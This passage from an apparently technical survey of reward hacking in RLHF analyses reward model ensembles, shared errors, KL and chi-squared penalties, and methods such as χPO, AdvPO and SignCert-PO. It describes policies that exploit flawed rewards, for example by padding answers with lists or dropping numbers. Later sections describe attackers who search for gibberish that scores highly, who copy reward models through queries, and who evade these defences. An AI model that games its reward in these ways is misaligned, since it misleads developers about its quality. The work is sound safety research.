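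The researchers also tracked how much the members disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy was trained on the mean, but to only about 1.2 times when it was trained with a variance penalty. So the policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses like B, which only some members overrate. Adding a fifth member to an ensemble of four brought little further benefit.

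The label noise in this experiment suited ensembles because randomly reversed labels don't favour any particular kind of answer, so the members have no consistent mistake to learn. Human labelers do make consistent mistakes. If they tend to prefer long answers, every member trained on their labels will probably learn to overrate length, and combining the scores won't remove the bias.

### Members with different pretraining

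Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and made the ensemble members more diverse. They pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in their random seed, which also determined which part of the pretraining text each one was trained on. Fine-tuning each version five times gave 25 reward models per size and task.

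These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But two reward models with different pretraining picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

The researchers then compared ensembles of five reward models whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles of five whose members didn't. For summaries of Reddit posts, they measured how often the best-of-n response beat one from the reference policy, with a larger reward model as judge. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, responses chosen by a single model won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for the ensemble with different pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. Weaker penalties let the policy move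 further from its reference, and the judge's score then often fell for policies trained on a single reward model or on an ensemble with shared pretraining. For policies trained on an ensemble with different pretraining, the score fell only when the members were the smallest size.

The decline was larger when measured by a second judge, Google's PaLM 2, than by the first. The first judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members and may have shared some of their errors. Tests that use such a judge probably make ensembles look safer than they are.

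The choice of rule mattered less here than in the earlier experiment. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, though cautious rules did slightly better with small members on the Reddit task. Together with the results on noisy labels, this suggests that cautious rules help mainly when individual members are unreliable.

### Errors that every member shares

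Even the ensembles with different pretraining had errors like the one that lets C win. In the helpful-assistant task, about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred responses than rejected ones. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The same happened with each of three members on its own. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summaries less useful.

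Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but not for responses far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimisation pushes the policy towards such responses because the ensemble gives them a high combined score.

More recent work puts numbers on how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J members whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

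σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging five reward models cuts the variance of the error from σ² to 0.2σ² if their errors are independent, but only to 0.6σ² if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can't bring the variance below 0.5σ². Five models reduce it as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and a thousand reduce it about as much as two.

In the earlier best-of-100 example, where quality and error had equal variance, the response selected by one reward model had an average quality of 1.77. With an ensemble of five models, the average would rise to 2.29 if their errors were independent, but only to 1.98 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. With an unlimited number of models and the same correlation, it would reach 2.05, compared with 2.51 for selection on quality itself.

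The errors of real reward models seem to be highly correlated. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge. Whenever that judge is wrong, all the members appear wrong together.

A second test avoided this problem by using school arithmetic questions with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 questions, and five reward models were used to select one. Selecting by the mean of the five scores gave a correct solution 10.0% of the time, and selecting by the minimum gave one 10.8% of the time, a difference of one question. The best single member reached 7.5%, and an ideal selector would have reached about 37%. Ensembles of five beat the average single member by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), so the benefit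 is probably real but small. The test is weak for comparing the mean with the minimum, because only about 3% of the solutions were correct.

Theory also supports averaging. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close enough to the gold reward on the base model's responses, the gains from optimising the proxy carry over to the gold reward. The same limit applies, because averaging brings an ensemble closer to the gold reward only to the extent that its members' errors cancel.

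An ensemble of reward models from different developers can still be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on the combined judgments of four language models, including Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward was the average logarithm of the probability that each judge gave to the answer "Yes" when asked about a solution. One low probability reduces this reward more than it would reduce an ordinary average. If three judges give 0.9 and one gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.29. Even so, the policy's accuracy on school arithmetic rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising.

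This evidence concerns model judges, which may share weaknesses that trained reward models lack. The fourth judge was also the model being trained, so it could have raised its reward partly by changing its own verdicts. But the other three judges were fixed, and their combined judgment didn't prevent the decline.

### Cheaper ensembles and what they lose

An ensemble of five large reward models needs five times the memory and computation of one. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare two ways to reduce this. If the backbone has M parameters, each reward head has L and each adapter (explained below) has A, an ensemble of k members needs the following.

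| Ensemble | Parameters | What the members share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | k(M + L) | At most their pretraining |
| One backbone, several heads | M + kL | The whole backbone |
| One backbone, several adapters | M + kL + kA | Most of the backbone |

Three separate reward models, each with a backbone of 7 billion parameters, have 21 billion parameters in total. Three heads on one shared backbone of width 4,096 have 7 billion plus about 12,000. Sharing the backbone makes the ensemble less diverse, because every head computes its score from the same vector. If the backbone maps a bad answer and a good one to the same vector, each head gives both answers the same score.

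Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow the ensemble members to differ more. Training adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix instead of changing the large matrix directly. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full update has 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000. Each member gets its own adapters, so it can compute a slightly different vector for the same text.

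Zhang and colleagues tested ensembles of three reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Adapters worked poorly on a backbone that had not learned to predict rewards, so the researchers first had to train the shared backbone on preference data. The members therefore also share part of their reward training. With best-of-n, the adapters did about as well as separate reward models, and both did better than several heads on one backbone. In reinforcement learning, policies trained with adapters scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, and those trained with several heads scored 4.20. The uncertainty in each score was about 0.1, so this difference could easily be chance. All the ensembles beat a single reward model. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward gave about the same results as using the mean alone.

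Weight averaging goes further and leaves only one model to run. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models and then average their weights, number by number. For linear heads on the same frozen backbone, this is exactly the same as averaging the scores, since

½(w1 · h) + ½(w2 · h) = ½(w1 + w2) · h

When reward models' backbone weights differ, averaging the models' weights is not equivalent to averaging their outputs, and averaging the weights of arbitrary networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. *WARM* relies on the observation that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model remain close enough for their weight average to work well.

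This requirement rules out members with different pretraining, which were the most effective in the T5 experiments. Weight averaging also produces only one score per response, so a developer can't take the minimum score or measure disagreement unless the original members are available. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that ensembles often take more compute to train or run, while single reward models can inherit systematic biases. Weight averaging reduces the compute needed to run an ensemble but keeps any bias the members share.

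### Does disagreement reveal bad responses?

The variance penalty treats disagreement between reward models as a sign of low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption in their synthetic set-up by comparing the gold reward with the disagreement between two reward models that differed only in their random seed. For ordinary responses from the reference policy, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in quality. For responses written by the Adv-RM attacker, the correlation was −0.70, or about half of the variation.

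It isn't certain which quantity the researchers plotted in the second figure, because the paper uses the same symbol for the difference between two scores and for the attacker's objective, R1 − λR2. Either quantity rises as the second model's score falls, if the first model's score stays about the same. The second model learned from the gold model's labels, so it is unsurprising that its low scores go with low gold rewards. The attacker also looked for responses on which the two models disagree. The correlation therefore shows that disagreement is informative about errors like B, but it provides no evidence about errors like C.

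The near-zero correlation for ordinary responses is consistent with earlier work. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes an ensemble built from copies of one pretrained model, each trained on a random half of the comparisons. According to Afrin and Shihab, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were only weakly related to its errors. Using those estimates to choose which comparisons people should label next was no better than choosing at random.

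Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalising disagreement throughout training isn't ideal. Early on, the policy still writes ordinary responses, and the penalty mostly adds noise to their scores and can lower the score of a good but unusual answer. The penalty becomes useful later if the policy has moved to responses on which the ensemble members disagree strongly. This may be why it helped in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, which continued until single reward models had been badly overoptimised.

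A developer could instead apply the penalty only when the reward models disagree more than they do on, say, 95% of the reference policy's responses. This would leave most ordinary scores unchanged and still lower B's score. Two correlations from one synthetic set-up aren't enough to show that such a threshold would work better in practice.

A threshold on disagreement would not catch an error that all the ensemble's members share. In Afrin and Shihab's statistical model, as members' errors become more correlated, the members disagree less but the ensemble becomes less reliable. Suppose an ensemble has five members, each with error variance σ². If their errors are uncorrelated, the expected variance between members is 0.8σ² and the error variance of their mean is 0.2σ². At a correlation of 0.9, the variance between members falls to 0.08σ², a tenth as much, while the error variance of the mean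 rises to 0.92σ², more than four times as much.

They also prove that no calculation using only the members' scores can detect a shared error. The scores would be the same whether C deserves its 5 points or deserves none and all three members are wrong by 5. To tell the difference, a developer needs outside evidence, such as a human judgement or an answer that can be checked. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses such evidence to weight a pool of models, choosing the weights to maximise the gold reward on a sample of prompts. Another learned judge is a poor substitute. Afrin and Shihab tried two from different model families, and the two judges' rankings had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

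### An attacker who can query the whole ensemble

An attacker who knows only one member of the ensemble relies on the other members sharing that model's errors. Adv-RM's attacks transferred poorly, which suggests that this approach will often fail, at least when the members come from different developers and the ensemble uses the lowest member's score.

The mean gives less protection, because a large enough error in one member can outweigh the others. TOMPA's most successful gibberish scored 43.8 on the Llama-based Skywork model, 26.3 points above GPT-5's answers. The same model scored random tokens 20.9 points below GPT-5's answers. If a second reward model scored the gibberish that far below GPT-5's answers, the mean of the two would still put the gibberish 2.7 points ahead. Adding a third model that agreed with the second would put it 5.2 points behind.

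An attacker who can query the ensemble as a whole can run TOMPA and reward-guided decoding against the combined score unchanged, because both need only a function that takes a response and returns a number. Adv-RM would need a second reward model from outside the ensemble to keep its responses bad, ideally one as different as possible from the ensemble's members.

An ensemble makes the search harder, but how much harder depends on how many errors its members share. Suppose each of five members overrates 1% of bad responses. If their errors are independent, all five overrate only one bad response in 10 billion, which an attacker has little hope of finding by sampling. If the members share a tenth of their errors, all five overrate about one in 1,000. The attacker then needs about 1,000 attempts on average, compared with 100 against a single model, which is still a small number. A search that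 uses earlier scores to guide later attempts, as TOMPA's does, may need far fewer attempts than blind sampling to find an equally rare response.

Afrin and Shihab also give a guarantee for random search. If an attacker draws K responses from a fixed distribution and the errors have no heavy tails, the ensemble overstates the quality of the highest-scoring response by at most √(2v · log K) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The term v bounds the spread of the error in the ensemble's mean score, and equals that error's variance if the errors are normal. For five members with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, v is 0.6, so the limit is 2.4 points for 100 responses and 4.0 for 800,000. A deliberate attacker can exceed this limit, because the guarantee covers a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the same bound on the errors holds for every response the search might reach. Adv-RM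 and TOMPA train policies to find responses for which it doesn't hold.

Ensembles also do little to prevent copying if their members are linear heads on one public, frozen backbone. The mean of several linear heads is also a linear head, so an outsider can recover it with the same 4,097 queries at a width of 4,096. The minimum is harder to recover because each answer comes from whichever head gives the lowest score, so the outsider has to work out which answers came from the same head. Once the outsider has a good copy of the combined score, they can do the rest of the search offline, where the provider can't see it.

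## Do conservative objectives prevent exploitation?

A developer with only one reward model, or with several that share an error, can train the policy on a conservative objective, which discounts reward where it may be wrong or where the policy has moved far from its reference. The KL penalty is the most common example, and most alternatives are meant to fix a weakness in it.

### What a KL penalty limits

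KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that the trained policy writes. A response that remains rare adds little to this average, even if training has made it far more likely. The logarithm turns a million-fold increase in probability into 13.8, and the average weights that number by the probability that the policy writes the response.

Suppose a reward model scores ordinary responses near 0 but gives one bad response 1,000. The reference policy writes the bad response with probability e^−20, or about once in 485 million attempts. A new policy writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, so its average reward rises by about 10. The bad response is now 4.9 million times as likely. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 15.4, so at a frequency of 1% the response adds 0.154 nats to the KL divergence. The slightly lower probability of all other responses subtracts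 0.010, leaving 0.14 nats. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.014, compared with a reward gain of about 10.

The same KL divergence can therefore be harmless or dangerous. Best-of-6 sampling uses about 1 nat and makes no response more than six times as likely. A policy that used the same 1 nat only to make the bad response more likely could produce it about 6% of the time.

A large enough β would prevent this, but it would also prevent most useful learning. Keeping the bad response's probability below 1% at the optimum requires a β of about 65. At that β, a response that is truly 2 points better than average becomes only 3% more likely.

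### The Catastrophic Goodhart theorem

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this failure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof assumes that rewards under the reference policy have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Then, for any reward M and any positive ε, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

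The proof constructs such a policy. To gain c points, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t. Average reward rises by roughly c or more, at a KL cost of about

(c/t) · log(c / (t · P(score > t)))

As t grows, the first factor shrinks, but the logarithm grows because such high scores become rarer. Which effect is stronger depends on the shape of the tail. The table gives the KL divergence, in nats, needed to gain at least about 10 points.

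| Threshold t | Heavy tail, P = t^−3 | Exponential tail, P = e^−t | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 10.0 | 500,000 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy by using rarer and more extreme responses. If true quality has a light tail, the policy's average quality then stays almost the same as the reference policy's. Reward can therefore grow without limit while quality doesn't improve, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic.

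They also prove a more hopeful result for errors that have light tails and are independent of quality. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(score/β). If the score is quality plus error, this factor splits into exp(quality/β) and exp(error/β). Because quality and error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality, so lowering β always shifts probability toward better responses. If quality has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches 0.

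The first theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. A run that samples 2.6 million responses has about a 0.5% chance of producing a response with probability e^−20. In that case, the response's rarity protects the developer and the KL penalty contributes almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They are more worried about developers who cap the KL divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target. Once the reward is large, a policy under a fixed cap may gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

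### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

A reward model accepts a finite number of texts, so its scores have a maximum and can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. They could still follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. Kwa and colleagues looked for this pattern in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short responses written by Llama-2-7B-chat.

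The OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The Llama responses matter most for the theorem, because a chatbot is a more realistic reference policy than a generator of random tokens.

Random samples reveal little about scores that occur once in a billion responses, so the researchers also ran a gradient-guided search. The best 133-token string it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. The string's log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.02 points. With the same KL divergence, best-of-n could draw about 1.7 million responses per prompt and would find a response scoring about five standard deviations above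 average.

TOMPA, which used no KL penalty, found much higher scores on newer reward models, but its outputs fit the same pattern. By the earlier estimates, a policy that wrote its gibberish 1% of the time would gain at most about 0.26 points, at a KL divergence of about 236 nats. Both searches covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so they don't rule out an exploit that needs less KL divergence.

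Light-tailed errors don't make a reward model safe, because the errors usually depend on the quality of the response. Suppose errors are large only for responses of middling quality, within one standard deviation of the mean, and the best responses have no error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, so even extreme selection can't raise average quality much more than one standard deviation above the mean. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

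A developer can rule out heavy tails by clipping scores at a maximum, but all responses that would have scored above it then get the same score. Clipping doesn't prevent other exploits. The process reward model that gave full marks to a stock opening sentence already had a maximum score of 1, and the sentence was only about 16 nats away in the earlier estimate.

### Penalising probability ratios directly

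Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average of π/π_ref over the trained policy's responses, minus 1

In the opening example, the bad response has a ratio of 4.9 million and appears 1% of the time, so the divergence is about 48,500. (Some papers define it with a factor of one half.) With β at 0.1, the penalty would be about 4,850 points, compared with a gain of 10.

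This divergence also measures how well the preference data cover a policy. Let C be the average ratio, so that C = χ² + 1. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is ε, a standard inequality (Cauchy-Schwarz) gives

average absolute error on the trained policy's responses ≤ ε · √C

Suppose the 1,000 points are entirely an error and the reward model is right about everything else. Its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.045, so it would look excellent in any test. For the new policy, √C is 220 and the limit on the average error is 10, exactly the size of the false gain. If a policy at most doubles any response's probability, C is at most 2 and the average error can't exceed 0.064. KL divergence gives no comparable limit, because a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy can still have a large average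 error.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) uses this property to modify DPO, which computes each response's implicit reward from log(π/π_ref). The modified method, χPO, uses π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) instead. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Under χPO, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

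They prove that with n comparisons and a suitable β, the trained policy falls short of any other policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the other policy's coverage figure. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as the best policy that the data cover well. It also can't be much worse than the reference policy, for which C is 1. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the least well-covered policy that training could choose.

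A simplified version of the researchers' example shows the difference. The reference policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time and a worthless answer almost as often. It also gives two rare answers, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The learner knows all of this except which rare answer is worth 1. About 14% of the time, 1,000 comparisons contain neither rare answer, so the learner has to guess.

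If the learner guesses wrong and β is 0.05, DPO gives the worthless rare answer a probability of 96%, while χPO gives it 0.5% and the safe answer 99%. DPO does better with a larger β, but even with the best choice, about 6% of its answers are worthless. If the learner guesses right, χPO does worse than DPO because it still gives the safe answer 99% of the time, for an average of 0.50, while DPO averages 0.98.

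The guarantee assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the network can represent the ideal policy. The bound on the shortfall contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of true rewards. This factor is about 22,000 for a range of 5, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the shortfall shrinks with more data than for predicting its size.

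Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting (β = 0.05, one pass), the two methods did equally well within the margin of error. χPO did much better when there was too much training or β was too small. Part of that advantage comes from χPO adding the chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which makes it stricter at the same β. Its win rate also fell after four passes, so it reduces overoptimisation but doesn't eliminate it.

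### A guarantee based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* arrives at the same divergence from a different assumption, that the proxy and the gold reward have a known correlation r on the reference policy's responses. If both rewards are in units of their standard deviations under the reference policy, then

gold gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

This guarantee is cautious. In the earlier best-of-n example, quality and error had equal variance, so r is 0.71. Best-of-4 raises the proxy by 1.03 standard deviations with a chi-squared divergence of 1.3. The formula guarantees a gold gain of 0.32, but the actual gain is 0.73. From n = 13 onwards, the formula guarantees no gain, although quality keeps rising.

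The formula also suggests how strong the penalty should be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on the same framework, gives the coefficient as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. A correlation of r = 0.9 gives 0.44σ, and r = 0.5 gives 0.87σ. To measure r, a developer needs gold scores for a sample of ordinary responses, and human judgments can supply only noisy ones.

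In a language-model experiment with a larger reward model as the gold reward, the reference policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the gold reward to 9.16, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best coefficient for each penalty using the gold reward, which a developer wouldn't have. But the chi-squared penalty performed well over a wider range of coefficients, which would make it easier to use.

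The choice of penalty matters more in tasks with many steps, where small changes in each action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a KL penalty on individual actions left the policy slightly worse than its reference. With a chi-squared penalty on the state-action pairs it reached, the policy's losses were about a third lower than the reference's. For a chatbot that gives one response to a prompt, measuring divergence over actions is equivalent to measuring it over state-action pairs. *Correlated Proxies* predicts that the two will differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

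### Cautious selection without training

A developer can also apply the chi-squared penalty when choosing among sampled responses, which turns best-of-n into a pessimistic version of itself. The policy that maximises average reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence gives each response the probability

π_ref(y|x) · max(0, r(x, y) − τ) / β

The threshold τ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To sample approximately from this policy, the developer draws n responses and finds the τ at which max(0, r − τ) averages β across them. They pick one response at random, with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds τ. Suppose five responses score 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6. With β at 1, τ is 1.5, so the method picks the response scoring 6 90% of the time and the one scoring 2 10% of the time. Ordinary best-of-5 always picks the response scoring 6. With β at 2, that response's share falls to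 60%.

The benefit appears when n is large. In the earlier example, where one response in 1,000 was strange and badly overrated, average quality under best-of-n fell from 1.4 for n = 100 to −0.4 for n = 1,000. With β at 0.1, the pessimistic rule approaches an average quality of about 1.25 as n grows, and picks a strange response about 4% of the time. The developer gets slightly less than the best achievable quality but can't ruin the result by drawing too many samples. This calculation assumes that strange responses are as rare as in the example and that the developer chose a reasonable β.

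Quantilisation, which *Correlated Proxies* lists as an alternative to a penalty, is simpler. The developer picks at random from the top share p of the reference policy's responses, ranked by score. No response becomes more than 1/p times as likely, so average harm is at most 1/p times that of the reference policy. The rule needs no assumption about the size or shape of the reward model's errors, but it needs a reference policy that rarely causes serious harm. With p at 0.1, the strange responses make up 1% of the selected ones and average quality is about 1.2. The developer gives up the extra quality that selection within the top tenth could have provided.

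### Training against the worst plausible reward

The penalties so far depend only on how far the policy has moved. Pessimism also uses information about the reward from the preference data. It judges each policy by the reward function that makes it look worst, out of all those consistent with the data. The policy therefore does best by choosing responses that score well under every plausible reward.

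Suppose the data are consistent with a reward between 0.9 and 1.1 for a familiar answer and between −1 and 7 for an unusual one. The unusual answer has the higher midpoint, but a policy that maximizes worst-case reward chooses the familiar one because the unusual one could be worth −1. If the unusual answer is worth 7, the policy gives up about 6 points.

The adversary must choose one reward function for the whole policy. Suppose two answers are worth 2 + u and 2 − u, where u is somewhere between −1 and 1. If the developer discounted each answer separately to its worst case, both would be worth 1. But no single u lowers both answers to 1, and a policy that gives each answer half the time averages 2 whatever u is. The ensemble penalties in the previous section are more cautious because they discount every response separately.

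Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, play this game with a single reward model. Their method, AdvPO, treats the backbone as fixed and considers only the head's weights uncertain. The uncertainty of a response with final vector h is

U = b · √(hᵀ M⁻¹ h)

M is the sum of hhᵀ over the responses in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. b sets how far the true weights may plausibly lie from the estimate. Suppose 100 responses in the data have the vector (1, 0), one has (0, 1), and the diagonal constant is 1. Then M has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response with the vector (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.10b, and one with (0, 1) has 0.71b, about seven times as much.

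AdvPO then compares the policy with a set of acceptable reference responses, such as good answers written by people. Let g be the policy's average vector minus that of the reference responses. The worst plausible head lowers the policy's advantage over these responses by

b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

and the policy maximises what is left, minus the usual KL penalty. Moving two units from the reference responses in the well-covered direction costs 0.2b, while the same distance in the other direction costs 1.4b. Comparing with the reference responses keeps the adversary from simply lowering every score at once.

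The theory behind the uncertainty formula assumes an infinitely wide network. M also leads AdvPO to understate the uncertainty somewhat, because a comparison is informative only about the difference between two responses' vectors, while AdvPO counts each vector in full. The method can't detect errors in the backbone. If the backbone gives a bad answer the same vector as a familiar good one, U is small. The developer also needs the reward model's training data to compute M, so they can't use AdvPO with many reward models from other companies.

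In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, U rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. Ordinary PPO training overoptimised the proxy, but AdvPO kept the gold reward high. The researchers then trained on real human preferences for two tasks, the Anthropic HH dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts. People and GPT-4 judged the results. The table gives the share of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost, with ties left out.

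| AdvPO compared with | Dialogues, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 36% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 37% / 31% | 74% / 17% |
| Penalty from an ensemble of three smaller models | 43% / 31% | 77% / 20% |

On summarization, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO also used the reference responses. AdvPO without these responses lost heavily to full AdvPO. Much of the gain on summarization therefore came from good reference responses, and a smaller part came from pessimism. Relying on these responses can also limit the achievable reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on dialogue to the uneven quality of its reference responses.

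### Discounting updates whose direction is uncertain

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) propose SignCert-PO, a newer method that needs neither the training data nor a second reward model. In GRPO, a response becomes more likely if its advantage (its score minus the average for its group) is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The researchers assume that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, which reinforce bad responses.

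They measure how easily each sign could flip. With a linear head w, a response's advantage A is w · (h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average vector. Changing w by a small vector of length s can change the advantage by at most s times the length of h − h̄. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

which they call the certified sign-preservation radius. SignCert-PO then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error the developer wants to guard against.

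Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but one lies at a distance of 1 from the group's average vector and the other at a distance of 10. Their radii are 0.5 and 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the first update keeps 80% of its strength. The second gets a weight of −1, which reverses the update and makes the response less likely. Ono and colleagues set ε so that a chosen share of the responses in each batch get negative weights. In one experiment, this share was 40%, so some of the reversed updates were probably right originally.

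The table shows how often each policy's responses beat human-written ones, according to a gold reward model or, for the two larger sizes, GPT-4.1 Nano. All policies were trained on the proxy reward except those in the first column of results.

| Task and policy | Before reward training | Ordinary training | Ensemble penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
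| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. The exception was Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, where it did no better than ordinary training and behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) was clearly ahead with 78.3%. On AlpacaFarm, a test of general instructions, ordinary training made both policies worse, while SignCert-PO raised both win rates above their starting points, though the gain for the 3-billion-parameter policy was within the margin of error. The ensemble used three smaller reward models to match the total size of the others,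 which probably weakened it.

SignCert-PO produced the largest gains with small reward models and little preference data. On the Pythia 1B task, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses dropped towards 50% under ordinary training but stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO. The method added almost no training time. It still needs a KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO when the penalty coefficient β was 0.001.

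Ono and colleagues also compared SignCert-PO with early stopping, in which the developer ends training before quality falls. On the Pythia 1B task, ordinary training reached its highest gold reward at a KL divergence of about 100, but that peak was lower than SignCert-PO's gold reward at the end of training. Early stopping needs no change to the objective, but it relies on quality declining gradually and on the developer measuring it often enough to notice. It also gives up any improvement that would have come later.

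### What changes with a deliberate attacker

The experiments with χPO, *Correlated Proxies*, AdvPO and SignCert-PO all used ordinary training. None gave an attacker access to the defended system and measured how often attacks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues deliberately searched for high-scoring strings, but to measure the tails of the score distribution, not to break a defence.

SignCert-PO's formula suggests why success in training may not carry over. The advantage equals the length of w times the length of h − h̄ times the cosine of the angle between them. Dividing by the length of h − h̄ leaves

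Δ = ‖w‖ · |cos θ|

The radius depends on the direction in which a response's vector differs from the average, not on the size of the difference. If an attacker finds a bad response whose vector differs from the average exactly along w, it gets the largest possible radius, and SignCert-PO reinforces it at almost full strength. A search that maximises the score may move in that direction, because doing so raises the score.

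Most of these methods also help only while a policy is being trained. If a developer uses the reward model to filter text from strangers, KL penalties and discounted updates don't constrain what the strangers write. The developer could still subtract AdvPO's uncertainty from each score, which should lower the scores of texts with unusual vectors. But an attacker who can query the combined score can optimise against it, as with an ensemble.

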